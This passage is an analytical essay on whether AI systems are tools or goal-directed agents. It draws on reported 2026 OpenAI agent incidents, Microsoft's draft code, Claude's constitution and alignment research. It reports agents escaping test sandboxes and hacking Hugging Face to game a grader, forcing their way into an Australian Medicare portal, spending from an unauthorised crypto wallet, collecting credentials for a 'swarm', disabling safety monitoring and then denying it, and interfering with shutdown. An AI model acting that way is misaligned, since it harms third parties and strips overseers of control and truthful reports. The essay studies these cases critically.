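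Altman's remark in the hearing was a fair description of GPT-4, which mostly answered questions. Afterwards, when reporters asked how soon AI might become self-aware, he spoke more broadly. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI* quotes him as saying that people should "keep talking about this as a tool" because it is so tempting to anthropomorphise it. That is advice about how to talk, and it is reasonable when the question is self-awareness. But goal-directed behaviour doesn't require awareness, so "creature" and "tool" are not the only options.

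In 2023 Altman also said that GPT-4 was good at "tasks, not jobs". In a January 2025 blog post, which Yudkowsky and Soares quote, he wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year.

### From ownership to behaviour

The investor Marc Andreessen went much further in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), calling the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He wrote that AI is mathematics and code, "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". He added that it has no goals, that it "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive", and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

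The first of two inferences here is that AI won't turn on people because they build, own, use and control it. Ownership is a legal relationship and doesn't determine what the thing owned will do, since some dogs bite their owners. Something that people fully control can't turn on them, but his opponents doubt that people will keep control of very capable AI, so he can't treat control as being as obvious as ownership.

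The second inference, from "not alive" to "no goals", needs the premise that only living things have goals. That is true if a goal is a felt desire, but then a machine without goals could still be dangerous. If having a goal just means steering towards an outcome, a chess computer has one without being alive. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another investment firm, also criticizes Andreessen for fitting so many questionable assumptions into one sentence.

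In notes on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs accuses him of a bait and switch. A few pages before comparing AI to a toaster, Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate". If he replies that he only meant the tutor would behave as if it were compassionate, people who worry about AI can likewise say they only mean it might behave as if it wanted to harm them.

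Andreessen also reasonably asked his opponents for a testable hypothesis. Researchers have since run some relevant tests. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Maybe me too'*, reported that in May 2026 Anthropic published findings on why Claude had blackmailed users in an experiment, and that the explanation involved online stories about evil AI. According to *Marc Andreessen on Builder Culture in the Age of AI* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, Andreessen blamed the people who wrote such stories and advised developers not to train AI on the stories.

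He may be right about the cause, but his advice is hard to reconcile with the 2023 essay. If the wrong training text can lead a model to blackmail people, it is not very reassuring that a company built and owns the model. He could say that the model was imitating a villain and wanted nothing, but that would make little difference to the person it blackmailed.

His general outlook has changed less. *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), in notes on a June 2026 interview, attributes many fears about technology to a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity. But *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), from his investment firm a16z, describes him as making a different argument, that both utopians and doomers expect change too quickly. That is a forecast about the pace of change, like Narayanan and Kapoor's,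 and it doesn't depend on whether machines can have goals.

### Blame and reassurance

Even if AI is goal-directed, people who insist on "tool" can defend the word by arguing that calling AI an agent helps companies escape blame, because the public then asks why the machine did it instead of who built and sold it. Margaryan's point about designers supports this argument, as does Holtgrave's painter, who has to answer for mistakes that bystanders would attribute to the robot. Marr's remark about accountability suggests that the worry is realistic.

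But calling an AI system an agent does not by itself excuse a company from liability. Employers are liable for much of what their human agents do, and California already bars companies from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. A person can believe both that AI systems are agents and that companies should pay for the harm those systems cause.

The opposite charge is that calling AI a tool plays down the risk. At the same Senate hearing, for example, IBM's Christina Montgomery said that AI is "just a tool, and tools can serve different purposes", and on that basis asked Congress to regulate particular uses and "not the technology itself", as Hendrix records. Her argument depends on the assumption that the danger comes from what people choose to do with AI. If a system can pursue a harmful goal that nobody gave it, rules about uses may not address the danger. The inference is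 doubtful even for ordinary tools, since governments set safety standards for cars regardless of how their owners will use them.

The word "tool" shouldn't be very reassuring even when it is accurate. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) argues that AI can be dangerous because it obeys too well. Its example is YouTube's recommendation system, which promoted controversy and misinformation because they increased engagement. It calls for tests before deployment, licences for high-risk models and liability rules, all of which would make sense whether or not the systems obey.

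Both sides also accuse each other of self-interest. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers", but he invests in AI companies and would gain if legislators thought of AI as an appliance like a toaster. Altman's motives are less clear. He called GPT-4 a tool in testimony that also asked the government to consider licensing powerful models, which would be an odd request from someone trying to play down the risk. But Andreessen's essay says some chief executives want regulation because it would protect them from competitors.

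## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026

Three years after Sam Altman told US senators to think of GPT-4 as a tool, OpenAI was publishing reports about AI agents that had done things nobody asked for. One agent had broken into an Australian government website. The Australian government complained to OpenAI, much as it would have complained to the maker of an ordinary machine that had gone wrong. It acted on the normative claim that AI systems should be treated as tools, even though the descriptive claim that they are tools seemed false in this case.

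### Nineteen cases

The disclosures followed a more serious incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out of the isolated computers meant to contain them. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, largely to find answers to the test.

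OpenAI later conceded that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard* reports. In September it released six reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October the total had reached 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The earliest case dates from January and the latest from 6 October.

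In one of the June cases, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused its request. In another, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it. In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission, then concluded the money was "effectively abandoned". In October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to file fraudulent reports of its findings.

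Forlini describes all 19 cases as misalignment, a term that covers any failure to follow instructions and any action that the developer neither authorised nor would have wanted. Both blunders and secret plans meet that definition, so the total is weak evidence about the agents' goals. It is also a poor guide to how often agents misbehave. Nineteen is a tiny number compared with the billions of test and training runs covered by OpenAI's retrospective review, but OpenAI may have missed other cases, since it did not notice three of the four it published in mid-October until August or September.

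### The Medicare portal

The breach in Australia is unusually well documented. In November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from them.

OpenAI had asked an internal model, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public products, to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from one Australian health body and failed. It then tried a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The site blocked it repeatedly, but the agent found a way in, retrieved public and non-public files, and wrote data to the server.

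| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
| 15 September | They confirm that the website has a weakness. |
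| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach. |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it. |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a review. |

OpenAI therefore took 83 days to tell the government, including at least 29 after its security team had recorded the breach. The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records (Compton, 2026, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*), and the government knew of no one whose personal information was affected.

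The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable". In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), he said he had expressed "extreme concern" to Altman that day, and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the breach and had then sent its notice to a public mailbox. He also announced a taskforce and said the government would seek advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. The inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026).

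New rules have been slower to arrive. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that one of the 18 recommendations is to "consider" making companies report AI safety incidents within a fixed time, and that another part of the package concerns options for a "failure to prevent" offence. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no new duty and set no start date. The government also plans an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

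### Who had to answer for it

Albanese described the agent as if it had wants, rather than as a tool. He said that it "didn't accept no for an answer" and looked for other ways to get the information "that it wanted". A journalist asked whether the AI had originated the breach itself or whether a foreign state was behind it. Albanese still held OpenAI responsible. He took the matter up with Altman, and the possible criminal charges concerned the company.

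OpenAI combined the two views in much the same way. It wrote that the Hugging Face incident involved "dangerous actions that no human directed", and also that companies must keep their systems under meaningful human control. It did not suggest that the lack of human direction excused it from that responsibility.

It is reasonable to hold OpenAI responsible whether its agents had goals or merely malfunctioned, because it could easily have prevented the harm. It could have limited what the agents were able to reach, and it had monitoring software that it did not run on the tests behind the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

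The government still bore some of the responsibility because its website had a weakness and its staff did not see the warning for a day and a half. In late September it ordered departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

A "failure to prevent" offence would suit this kind of case. Serious crimes usually require intent or some other guilty state of mind, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted its agent to enter the portal. Australia already holds companies liable for foreign bribes paid by their associates unless they had adequate procedures to prevent them. A similar offence for AI would let prosecutors ask what the company did to control its agents, without proving what anyone intended. It would also avoid the difficulty in *Quoine*, where the judges looked at what a programmer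 knew.

### Three explanations of the behaviour

Nobody asked the agent to break into a website, but that doesn't mean it had a goal of its own. It could have pursued its user's goal too hard or made a mistake.

The best evidence for unintended goals comes from the Hugging Face incident. The test required agents to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a particular weakness. Most of the agents had already obtained the text by cheating, but some had read online that the grading program also checked how an agent found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to try to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check.

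*The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* argues that the agents were gaming the grader rather than doing the assigned task. The test's public instructions limit both the target and the method, so the attack is hard to predict if we assume that the agents wanted to follow instructions. It is much easier to predict if we assume that they were trying to get a high score. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks that training probably rewarded cheating whenever the grading program failed to detect it. OpenAI found that attempts at complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training reinforced these attempts.

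Some agents strayed even further from their tasks. The agents had found a way to leave messages for one another, and a few stopped working on their own problems and began collecting passwords and access for what they called the "swarm". Neither the user nor the test had given them that aim. Other agents read the same messages and refused to take part, one because the activity was "clearly unethical". So even if this aim was a goal in the relevant sense, copies of the same model did not reliably share it.

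ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two later cases in which agents doing routine coding work weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". "Benign" can only describe the agents' aim, since weakening a safety monitor is harmful whatever the reason.

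Persistence also played a large part in July. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during it. An agent that will not give up on a task it cannot do by permitted means will eventually try other means. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point about an earlier disclosure. He describes early forms of instrumental convergence in the service of the assigned task. Instrumental convergence means that very different goals tend to call for the same means, such as money or access.

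This is probably also the best explanation of the Medicare breach. The agent was looking for data on medical spending, failed at one source and forced its way into another. Its publicly known behaviour is all consistent with trying to do the research it was given. But an agent that was only pursuing a good score would have done the same, so the two goals are as hard to tell apart here as the coin and the right-hand wall were in CoinRun.

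Error explains some details better than either kind of goal does. In one of the monitoring cases, an agent was told not to send messages while it searched a chat history. It read this too literally and turned off automatic alerts to the security team. In July, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then accepted a "GO" from another agent as permission.

If these were only errors, it is suspicious that they so often helped the agent continue its task, because misunderstandings should make agents stop too early about as often as they make them go too far. But an agent that wrongly stops would never appear in a list of incidents, so we can't tell from the published cases whether the errors more often made agents go too far. Error is also a less natural explanation for the other monitoring case, where the agent removed a monitor and then told the user that it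 had not, although models do sometimes give false accounts of their work for no apparent purpose.

If sub-goals count, the descriptive claim is false of these agents whether they were too persistent or cared about their scores, because nobody gave the Medicare agent the sub-goal of getting past the blocks. The claim would be unaffected only if the behavior was plain error. The right remedy still depends on which of the first two explanations is correct. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, which is a sensible treatment for too much persistence. But a model that cares about its score might learn to stop only when it expects the grader to reward stopping.

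### How to test for goals

We can tell the explanations apart by changing the circumstances and watching what the agent does, as with the dairy that closes.

| Change | If the agent has another goal | If it is too persistent | If it made an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it an easy, permitted way to finish the task | It still misbehaves where that serves the other goal | It mostly stops misbehaving | It still makes the error |
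| State clearly the rule that it broke | It may still break the rule, especially if it expects nobody to check | It breaks the rule less, but perhaps still does on hard tasks | It mostly stops |

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the general idea into a number. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. The prediction assumes that the system favours options that serve the goal, to whatever degree best fits its behaviour, and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, the measure is:

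goal-directedness = average of log₂(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* is the probability that the goal-based prediction gave to the option the system chose, and *q* is the probability from a random guess. The main example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the cheese is on each side half the time, a random guess is right half the time, so *q* is 0.5. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores log₂(1/0.5), which is 1 bit.

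| Mouse | Score for the goal "get the cheese" | Score for the goal "be on the left" |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese nine times in ten | 0.53 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 1 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, but its score for pursuing cheese is correctly zero. The measure can therefore be used to compare rival hypotheses about a system's goal, as long as the goals sometimes favour different choices. If the cheese were always on the left, the first and third mice would behave identically, and no calculation based on their behaviour could distinguish them. In small grid worlds, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score fell, as it should, when they made a program's moves more random.

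The measure is much harder to use on an agent with internet access, because somebody has to list the possible goals and work out which actions would serve each one. An agent researching medical spending has far too many options for that.

Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) took a more practical approach in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They gave models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic a goal and measured how fully the models used their abilities to reach it. The tasks involved blocks in a simulated world, and required the models to gather information, think hard and carry out plans. Smaller tasks showed what each model was able to do, which let the researchers estimate how well it would do on the whole task if it really tried:

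goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result expected from its abilities − random result)

Suppose random stacking would give a tower 40 centimetres high, and a model's abilities should let it reach 100. If it builds a tower of 85, it scores 45/60, or 0.75. A low score means the model didn't fully use its abilities, perhaps because it took one careless measurement when several would have been better. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Their scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging or discouraging prompts changed them only moderately.

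This is decent evidence that goal-directedness is a stable property of a model and differs from raw ability. But the test covers goals that people supplied, so a high score would not show that a model has any other goals. The test also measures effort whether or not the effort was permitted, so an agent that broke into a government website to finish its research could score very well.

Shutdown tests come closer to separating the three explanations. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's model o3 had interfered with a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, then found that the models they tested stopped interfering when told clearly that shutting down took priority over finishing the task. This suggests that the interference came from conflicting instructions or too strong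 a tendency to finish the task, rather than from a drive to survive. Palisade later found that some models still interfered at times despite explicit instructions, so this explanation may not hold for all of them.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the computer systems around it. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. This result fits more than one explanation. The model may not be pursuing a fixed goal in all circumstances, or it may want a high score but behave better when it expects someone to object. OpenAI is also developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

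### How far a developer can rule out bad goals

A company has better evidence than the public does, because it can read its models' written reasoning and rerun its tests. In October 2026 METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, reviewed how well another company, Anthropic, had used such evidence. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

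METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

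METR's reason for agreeing will become less reassuring as the models improve. If a company could show that its models had no dangerous goals, that conclusion would remain useful for more capable models trained in the same way, but if it can only show that they are too weak to do much damage, it has to start again with each new model. The review makes it hard to accept a developer's assurance that its AI is just a tool, if that means the AI pursues nothing of its own, although the review is not evidence that Anthropic's models have dangerous goals.

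### The Public Citizen suit

On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

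In their legal argument, the plaintiffs ask a court to judge the companies' building of the models like any other business practice. This fits the normative claim, since the companies have to answer for what they make. But the warnings are partly about systems that might escape their makers' control, which tools with no goals of their own would be much less likely to do. The plaintiffs can consistently use both the legal argument and the warnings, and a system that might act against everyone's wishes is a stronger reason to restrain its maker than one that only follows instructions.

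They are also asking for an order to stop development, rather than the damages sought in most liability cases. Damages would compensate people after an agent had harmed them, which is little use if the harm is a catastrophe or the agent keeps running. The order would apply while the companies still control their models.

The executives' warnings show that the companies knew of a possible danger and carried on, which could matter a great deal to a claim of unfair conduct. The plaintiffs would need evidence from incidents and tests to establish that any present model has dangerous goals, because the warnings do not show this.

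## Microsoft's draft code and the attempt to build AI that behaves as a tool

Unlike the plaintiffs in the Public Citizen suit, who want to stop companies from building more advanced models, Microsoft wants to keep building them while keeping people in control. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a draft rulebook for the company's own MAI models, comes close to the design claim that engineers ought to build AI that behaves as a tool. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that Microsoft released the draft on 14 September and cited recent hacking campaigns by AI agents as proof that "there's no time to waste".

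### What the draft requires

Woollacott describes meaningful human control over AI as the draft's single overriding objective. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), this ranks above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) gives the fullest account of the rules. The code takes priority over the policies of the business that deploys the model, which take priority over individual users' preferences.

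Suppose the grocery used one of these models to order its stock. The shop and the model would agree on when the work ends, and the model would need new permission to start again. It should have no more access to the shop's computers than it needs. If a supplier's web page contained the instruction "order four hundred cases", the model should treat that instruction as having no authority.

Several of the rules address behaviour that researchers and OpenAI have already seen in OpenAI's models.

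| Rule in Microsoft's draft | Similar behaviour by OpenAI's models |
|---|---|
| Never resist interruption, correction or shutdown | o3 interfered with a shutdown script in 7 of 100 test runs. |
| Never hide actions or information from human auditors | An agent removed a safety monitor and told the user that it had not. |
| Give no authority by default to messages from other AI systems | An agent accepted another agent's "GO" as permission to run unauthorised code. |
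| Fail the task if success would meaningfully violate the code | An agent forced its way into a government website to get data on medical spending. |

The last rule is probably the most useful. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) explains that models would have to consider any violation a failure, because AI can go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. If training really gave a model this priority, it would have no reason to get past a block on a website, since getting the data that way would no longer count as a success. As Hennis points out, customers will have to get used to a model that sometimes leaves a job unfinished because it is working as designed.

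Microsoft is not yet training its models on the draft code. It opened a six-week consultation and promised a revised version towards the end of 2026, to guide development from 2027. Microsoft presents the code as a north star and makes no guarantee about how its models perform today, so the draft is good evidence of what Microsoft wants but does not show how its models behave. The code would not cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts.

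### Rules that a tool would not need

Most of Microsoft's rules would be pointless if AI systems could only ever be tools, just as it would be pointless to tell a dishwasher not to hide information from its owner.

Ordinary machines also need some rules about stopping. Safety standards require a chainsaw's chain to stop when the user lets go, because a part might fail, and engineers can meet that standard by fitting a better brake. A rule against hiding things from auditors, however, is useful only if the system might otherwise evade their checks, which is goal-directed behaviour. Microsoft seems to expect systems that could behave this way. MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) reports that the draft predicts superintelligent AI within a decade and describes "containing, controlling, and aligning" it as one of humanity's greatest challenges.

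The draft also differs from the design claim because it regulates models' behaviour but not their goals. An employee can accept dismissal without protest and still have wanted to keep the job. Similarly, a model could have goals that nobody gave it and still obey every rule in the code, as long as it always put the rules first. Microsoft AI comes closer to the design claim in its description of "humanist superintelligence", which would be problem-oriented, tend to specialise in particular fields, and not have "high degrees of autonomy". But the draft still allows models to work autonomously, provided only that they show people any operation with lasting effects before running it. This condition is a small part of Karnofsky's proposal that AI should display its plans instead of executing them.

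The draft requires Microsoft's models to refuse to help with chemical or biological weapons, whoever asks. In one respect this makes them less like tools, since a hammer works equally well for a carpenter and a burglar. A system that always did what its user wanted would be a better tool, but it would also be more dangerous, and developers who say they want AI to be "just a tool" rarely want such a system.

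### Nadella's insiders

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave customers different advice in a post on X on 10 October. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that Nadella told companies to treat advanced models as insider risks, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker. He didn't mean that the models are malicious.

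Nadella's comparison of AI to a member of staff is consistent with Microsoft's aim of keeping AI under human control, because the comparison concerns security and he wants people to keep all the authority. Companies should "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", he wrote, by deciding for themselves what a model can reach, recording what it does, and keeping an emergency brake that lets an authorised person stop it mid-task. Bloomberg's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) adds that companies should not simply rely on assurances from the makers of a model. This position fits the normative claim that people own AI systems and answer for them.

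Nadella's two dangers are also compatible with the descriptive claim, because tools can malfunction and thieves can steal them. He doesn't mention that a model might pursue a goal nobody gave it, although most of his controls would help with that too. If the grocery's program can't spend more than €1,000 without a manager's approval, the limit applies whether a large order comes from a mistake, a hacker or the program's own plan to get a discount.

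Nadella's advice is harder to reconcile with the draft code. Under the code, the model is supposed to control itself, while Nadella tells companies to put the controls outside the model and "trust the model the least". Microsoft can reasonably do both, since its code might fail. A model that accepted shutdown 99.9% of the time would still resist 1,000 times in a million attempts, and external controls would matter in those cases.

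However, a brake only works if the model can't tamper with it, and OpenAI's agents have already weakened monitoring meant to catch them. Nadella also calls transparent reasoning "non-negotiable" but admits that nobody knows how to make a model's account of itself reliably faithful. He is asking the companies that deploy models to take responsibility for systems whose behaviour he says they can't trace to the training data or the weights. That is fair where a spending limit would prevent the damage, but it is harsher on a small business that couldn't have detected the problem with any check it could afford.

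### Anthropic's case against obedience alone

Anthropic has taken a different approach with the constitution for its model Claude, a long document that explains how Claude should act and why. The current version, *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), discusses training an AI to care only about conforming to an outside source, such as a company or a rulebook. Such an AI might refuse to help build a bioweapon because the rulebook forbids it, without caring about the people the weapon would kill.

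Anthropic concedes that this approach has advantages, because an AI without values of its own is less likely to resist human control on the basis of those values. But it gives three reasons for caution:

- If the AI ever stopped conforming in some situation, it would have no other ethical grounding.
- Training for obedience and indifference might affect the AI's character in other, undesirable ways.
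- An AI without values would be less like a human mind, and people have very little experience with minds that are not like theirs.

The Hugging Face incident somewhat supports the reason about ethical grounding, since one of OpenAI's agents refused to help the "swarm", calling its activity "clearly unethical". A model guided only by obedience might have followed whichever message sounded most like an order. This is only one case, and the agent's stated reason may not have caused its refusal, but it shows how values could serve as a backup when control has failed.

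Anthropic's values also help protect against the people giving the orders. A perfectly obedient model would help whoever controlled it rig an election, and Bryson's main fear about AI is that people will use it to seize power.

By contrast, Max Harms, an alignment researcher, sees danger in giving AI any goal other than deference to human control. In Wilbin's summary, Harms proposes making AI "corrigible", or willing to accept correction, with that deference as its only objective. Developers would reward a model for shutting itself down or surrendering power, and would not train it to have any moral values. Harms argues that any other goal, even making the world good, gives an AI a reason to resist. For example, switching off a model halfway through curing malaria would frustrate its goal if it wanted the cure, but not if it only wanted to defer.

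The best argument for building AI that behaves as a tool is that developers will probably get some of a model's values wrong, and they can fix those mistakes only if the model lets them. A model with slightly wrong values and a strong commitment to them could be worse than one with no values.

Anthropic partly accepts this argument. For now, its constitution gives human oversight priority over Claude's wider ethics. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse to take part, but it must not lie, sabotage its work or escape to avoid correction or shutdown. Microsoft would also have its models refuse some harmful requests. In practice, both companies want a model that refuses to do certain things and never resists when people stop it, but they disagree about whether the model should care about the reasons for behaving this way.

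*Claude's Constitution* leaves much to Claude's judgement, which worries people who want a stronger guarantee. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution* would prefer a formal way to make AI accept correction, and expresses dismay that the state of the art is to describe the desired personality in ordinary language. Microsoft's draft is open to the same complaint because its rules, though stricter, are also written in English, and someone still has to get the model to follow them.

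### Can training make it true?

Training can reward the right behaviour and still produce the wrong goal, so building AI that behaves as a tool is not as easy as it would be under Bryson's premise that builders determine a robot's goals. Microsoft could give the same top score to two models that never resist shutdown in any test, even if one doesn't mind stopping and the other has learned that tests punish resistance.

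In a somewhat encouraging study from Anthropic, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models on different kinds of material and compared their behaviour in a test built around fictional dilemmas. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing temptation. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

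Training directly on cases like those in the test was less useful, because the models improved on that test but not on separate audits.

This is decent evidence that training can change behaviour in situations it did not cover. It also suggests that Microsoft should explain the reasons for its rules, and not just train models on examples of accepting shutdown. But if a model accepts shutdown because it has learned why human control matters, it has something close to a value. The most reliable way to make a model behave like a tool may be to give it reasons to want to, which ordinary tools don't need.

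The results come from older models, and a model that scores near zero on one test could still misbehave often elsewhere. Jack Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

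These findings are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training fails to carry over. Lindsey's statement is a general judgement, not an experimental result, but it deserves considerable weight. The team can see much more of the models than outsiders can and has little reason to make Anthropic's methods look worse than they are. For now, training can make a model behave more like a tool in many situations, but no developer can show that the model will do so in all of them.

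### Teaching a model to call itself a tool

A company could also train a model to *describe* itself as a tool. David Dalrymple, an alignment researcher, objected to this on the podcast *Your Undivided Attention*. When developers train systems to present themselves as having no internal states, he said, "we're actually training them to lie to us and lie to themselves". He thinks any system as intelligent as these must have developed its own opinions and beliefs. In his view, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was very deceptive in claiming to have no preferences, while Anthropic's approach makes Claude more trustworthy overall.

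The objection assumes that the descriptive claim is false. A model with no preferences would be telling the truth when it denied having any. Dalrymple's impression of GPT-5.2 is weak evidence on this point, but researchers could test the claim without deciding whether the model is conscious. They could offer a model many choices between two kinds of task. If it picked the same kind 80% of the time, regardless of order and wording, and still said that it had no preference, its report would be wrong.

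If such reports are wrong, training a model to give them would defeat one purpose of Microsoft's code. Bishop (2026) notes in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft bars models from hiding their reasoning. An auditor who asks about a model's preferences will get unreliable answers if the model has learned to deny having them.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, worries about the opposite mistake. Anthropic's constitution discusses whether Claude might have well-being, and eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’* reports that Suleyman called this "really, really dangerous". He is concerned that such language encourages both the model and its users to treat the model's output as evidence of something humanlike. This is also a fair point. If developers train a model on text about its possible feelings, its later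 statements about feelings are very weak evidence of whether it has them. The same is true if they train it to deny having feelings.

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) give Dalrymple some support in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to attend to its own processing, then adjusted internal features associated with deception and role-play. The model claimed to have experiences in 96% of trials with these features turned down, compared with 16% when they were turned up. Its denials of experience could therefore be a kind of act. But the experiment concerned consciousness rather than goals, and turning down the features might also make the model fall back on imitating human writers, who do have experiences.

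In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua, Betley and colleagues tested whether a model's self-description changes its behavior. They trained GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, to claim that it is. The new model expressed dislike of having its reasoning monitored, sadness about being shut down and a desire for more autonomy, although none of these opinions appeared in the training data. It sometimes acted on them in practical tasks but remained cooperative.

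This supports Suleyman's worry that a model's ideas about itself can affect how easy it is to control. Dalrymple could reply that the training revealed preferences that GPT-4.1 had learned to conceal. These explanations are hard to tell apart, and the experiment doesn't show that training a model to call itself a tool would make it safer.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varied how the training text portrayed AI in general, and measured how often the models chose misaligned actions. Adding many documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misaligned AI increased it. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

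The inference that AI will behave as a tool because people treat it as one looked weak when the only pressure was on the owner, as with the grocery that had to pay for odd orders. These experiments suggest that how people treat AI can affect its behavior more directly, since what they write about it can end up in the text used to train it. But the best models in the study by Tice and colleagues still chose the misaligned action about one time in eleven, and those models were much smaller than the ones companies now sell as agents.
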